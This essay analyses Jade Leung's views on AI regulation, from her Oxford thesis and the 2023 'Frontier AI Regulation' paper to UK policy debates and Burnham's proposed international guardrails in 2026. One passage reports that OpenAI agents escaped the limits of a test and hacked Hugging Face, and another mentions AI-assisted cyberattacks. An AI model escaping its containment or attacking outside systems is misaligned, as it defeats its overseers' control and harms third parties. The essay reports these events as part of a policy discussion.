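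The other reply is that harm has begun to follow the scores, at least in cyber-security. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack that forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. This is a big change from the low-level activity that Google described in April 2025. But the figures cover only one month, and part of the rise could come from victims getting better at spotting AI's involvement. The total also doesn't show how serious the attacks were or how much AI contributed to them.

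Nobody can predict the date or size of a future disaster from AISI's graphs, as the objection says, but Leung's argument requires only a fair chance that abilities measured in tests will become useful to attackers before defences are ready. That now looks likely in cyber-security. The case is weaker for biological weapons, where the public evidence still consists of tests and laboratory studies. Ministers who want to prepare for that risk have to act before there is any record of harm.

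## Her views on regulation, public authority and international cooperation

When a test shows that an AI model is dangerous, someone has to decide what to do about it and enforce that decision. Leung has worked on who that should be since her doctorate. She has answered the question as an academic, an OpenAI employee and a government official, all before she became the Prime Minister's AI Adviser.

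### A prediction about power

Leung submitted her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), while working at GovAI. Its question is who will govern AI, rather than who should. She puts AI in a small class of "strategic general purpose technologies", which have many uses and could create vast economic value and substantially affect national security. Her main claim is that the politics of such technologies follow a pattern, so history is some guide to what will happen with AI.

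In this pattern, researchers make the early discoveries, often with public money because companies avoid such risky research. Companies then turn the discoveries into products, the industry grows quickly, and the state becomes little more than a customer. This lasts until a disruption such as rivalry with another country or public alarm leads the state to try to regain control, mainly through law. It restricts what companies and researchers can send abroad and presses companies to serve national defence.

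Leung checked this against the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography and found that it broadly fitted, with two qualifications. Governments kept more control where the industry depended on them as a buyer. Companies also did not act as a bloc, and those the public had barely heard of were more willing to sell to the military.

She concluded that the state would govern AI more than people expected. She predicted that American AI companies would face tighter laws, although some commentators thought they were too big to regulate. She also expected AI researchers to lose influence, even though protests by Google's staff had recently helped push the company out of a Pentagon project.

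Three cases from one country are a small sample, and Leung accepted that AI might be the exception, for instance if a single company became rich enough to escape the pattern. The thesis contains little about Britain, but British politics in 2026 looks a lot like the last phase she describes, because public alarm and warnings from the security services have led MPs to demand new laws.

Her prediction about researchers is harder to judge. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry began in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They clearly had some influence on MPs, but they had already left their companies, which fits her view that researchers would find it hard to change an employer's course from inside.

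Clifford called the thesis "superb" when he interviewed her for more than two hours on his podcast, in the episode *What does history tell us about the future of AI?* (2021). He therefore knew her work on governance well before either of them advised a Prime Minister.

### From companies to a public body

In 2018, while still writing her thesis, Leung argued that companies should lead on AI governance. She was speaking at Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good. The transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), sets out her reasons. She argued that laws treat technology as fixed, so they soon go out of date, and that a state's authority stops at its borders, while the problem is global. She also thought governments understood too little about AI, and would therefore either clamp down out of fear or do too little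 too late. AI companies, in her view, had the experts, saw new developments first and already worked across the world.

Leung assumed that companies cared about profit, and argued that this could push them to behave well, because bad behaviour brings costly regulation and drives away customers and staff. Her best example was companies that make DNA to order. They began voluntarily screening orders for signs of malicious use, and a couple of years later the US government made this its policy.

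The weak point in Leung's argument is that fear of regulation works only if the state can carry out the threat, and she had just argued that states were bad at this. It might also be cheaper for a company to look responsible than to be responsible. Leung conceded part of this when she took questions, saying that some companies did not care about safety and ethics and "can get away with it".

Her emphasis had changed by September 2024, when she told TIME, as AISI's Chief Technology Officer, that "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" should decide how to govern AI. She said those decisions, by definition, had to come from outside the organisations developing the models.

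Leung's 2018 and 2024 views differ partly because she was asking who should start AI governance in 2018 and who should have the final say in 2024. In the 2018 talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, she said companies were not enough by themselves, since they cannot pass laws and outsiders are often better at monitoring them. She wanted a system led by companies but "publicly accountable". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum reads the talk similarly, suggesting that companies might be best placed to help develop standards that later inform a law, even if they do not act in the public interest overall.

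But she also seems to have changed her mind. She had argued earlier that companies should lead AI governance in its early stages, and it was still at an early stage in 2024. The most likely reason for the change is that her doubts about governments no longer applied. She had thought they lacked expertise, and by 2024 she was helping to run a team of experts inside one. She was also speaking to a magazine on behalf of a public body, so she was unlikely to say that companies should do its job. She does not appear to have explained the change.

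### The 2023 proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published in July 2023, falls between the two statements in both time and substance. Leung was then OpenAI's governance lead. GovAI lists the paper first among her featured publications, but its proposals belong to all 24 authors, who came from AI companies, universities, think tanks and elsewhere. Leung is the fourth listed author and, according to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim.

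"Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use. And abilities spread, because others can copy a model, steal it or download it if the developer has published it.

These problems make it risky to regulate AI only where people use it. If a hospital uses an AI system badly, a health regulator can step in. If anyone can download a model that helps to design a weapon, there may be no regulator in a position to step in and no way to recall the copies. Leung and her co-authors therefore want rules that start while a company is still developing the model.

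"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes starting with safety standards written by experts from inside and outside the industry. The standards would require much the same steps as those in the paper on extreme risks that Leung had co-written two months earlier, from tests before release to monitoring afterwards. Outsiders would also examine the model. Companies would have to register and report on their work, because a regulator would otherwise know only what they chose to publish.

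The last part of the proposal is enforcement. The mildest option is for companies to regulate themselves and seek certificates of good practice. A stronger one is a public authority that can punish companies for breaking the standards. The strictest is licensing, under which a company would need permission to release a frontier model, or perhaps even to develop one. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls self-regulation "an important first step" but argues that governments will have to intervene. This differs considerably from Leung's talk, though it keeps the idea that companies act first.

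The paper considers the objection that regulation could hold back innovation, including research on making AI safer, and could weigh most heavily on small developers. In response, it recommends that the rules cover only the most capable models, keep the burden as low as possible and change as knowledge improves. This helps most small companies, but it depends on a sensible definition of "frontier" models, which the paper describes as difficult to produce.

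Another risk is regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies might even welcome licensing, because it could keep out competitors. The paper's remedies include involving academics and civil society in setting standards, and giving regulators enough expertise of their own. Readers may find this less reassuring because several of its authors, including Leung, worked for companies that would have needed the licences, though the proposals would also have limited what those companies could do.

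Britain has since built much of the expertise that the paper called for, but has not made oversight compulsory. AISI examines models as an outside expert, but developers do not have to register with it, report to it or wait for its verdict. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory reporting of incidents and the power to stop a release. The paper had addressed most of these three years earlier.

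### Access by agreement or by law

The government had once intended to legislate. On 8 July 2025, five weeks before Leung's appointment, an MP asked about compulsory testing before release. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". It had not done so when Leung stepped down. On 23 September 2026, the day the Cabinet Office announced her change of roles, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

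Leung has taken no public position on whether Britain should now pass an AI law. Her name on the 2023 paper shows what she was willing to support while at OpenAI, but not what she told Starmer or Burnham.

The best argument for relying on agreement is that it has worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A company may also be franker with a tester that can't fine it. Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, and a company that disliked a British rule could release its model late in the UK or not at all. Ministers also worry about growth. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker described a British fear that regulation would impede growth, as it is thought to have done in Europe, but argued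 that the two are compatible (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Ministers have also argued that existing law already provides much of the regulation AI needs. According to Westminster Brief, one told MPs in 2026 that many rules apply to AI "at the point of use" and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots. But the 2023 paper explains why such rules may come too late for the most dangerous models.

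The case for legal powers became stronger during 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the hack. Then the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons. Anthropic had previously given AISI early access to its Mythos models, so even a company that has cooperated closely can apparently stop when it chooses.

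The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The last may matter most, because a company could still release a model after AISI told it about a serious problem.

People who want a law disagree about how far it should go. In the same Lords debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, another peer praised AISI and asked for a fairly short law that would make existing regulators follow a set of principles. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complains that Britain has stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models, and wants compulsory testing before release. He points out that most frontier companies have already agreed to voluntary principles, drawn up in Seoul, that could largely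 serve as the basis for this testing.

A narrow power to demand access now looks justified, because the main argument against it was that companies were cooperating anyway. A British law could cover models that companies want to sell in the UK, but it would have much less effect on a model that an American company uses only internally.

### Burnham's answer

Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees, and the government published a two-page letter from him to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), the same evening. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four "guardrails" he wants countries to accept:

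- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. In the meantime he has asked companies to be transparent and has offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, which leaves the voluntary system in place. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that dedicated British legislation would have to wait for the international effort.

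The guardrails on reporting and independent checks are close to what Leung and her co-authors proposed in 2023, but they have no means of enforcement yet. Byrne wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the same principles. But the committee wanted new British laws as well as an international convention, and warned that each approach has limits if a government pursues it alone.

Burnham does share Leung's view of who should be in charge. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 23 September that he said governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. Leung, who was still his adviser, had said much the same to TIME two years earlier. But many others also held this view by 2026, and there is no public evidence that he got it from her.

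### A baseline of consensus

Leung spoke most clearly about international cooperation on the RSAC panel of April 2025, when she was AISI's Chief Technology Officer. According to ITPro, she said countries needed "some baseline of consensus about what we're actually talking about", meaning AI's capabilities and risks. She thought this especially important for risks that cross borders, where "you can't really do much about it in a given country".

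She was asking governments only to agree on what the danger is, which has to come before any treaty on how to respond. If two countries test the same model in different ways, one may call it safe and the other dangerous, and neither can easily hold the other to a promise about dangerous models.

AISI had been working on this since its first year. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would work together on testing, standards and research, and could use each other's methods. A partnership with Canada followed in May, with plans to share expertise and lend each other staff. AISI also provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, for which 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations sent representatives. That report is probably the closest to the baseline Leung had in mind. AISI hoped to build a wider network of such institutes,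 and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help. Leung was a senior figure at AISI throughout, although public accounts don't describe her role in the negotiations.

The main difficulty is that the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are rivals. Both signed the declaration at Bletchley in 2023, but China was not one of the 11 signatories that agreed there to work together on testing. In February 2025, less than three months before Leung spoke, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that China signed. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but needs the support of both the United States and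 China.

Leung's thesis gives reasons to doubt that governments will cooperate on AI. She thought US-Chinese competition over AI might be the defining great-power contest of the age, and she expected governments in such contests to restrict the movement of technology and knowledge. A government that fears falling behind has little reason to slow its own companies or show a rival how its models work.

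The two countries are rivals, but neither would gain from an AI system that nobody can control. Both belong to the G20, and they can compare testing methods without handing over their models. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries for this kind of work. None of this removes the incentive to race, but it makes agreement on measurement more likely than agreement on limits.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which will give an early sign of how far international cooperation can go. Burnham's compact would need American and Chinese officials to accept shared definitions and tests and to let independent experts check their companies. They could accept the definitions and tests, which are all that Leung asked for in 2025, and still refuse the independent checks.
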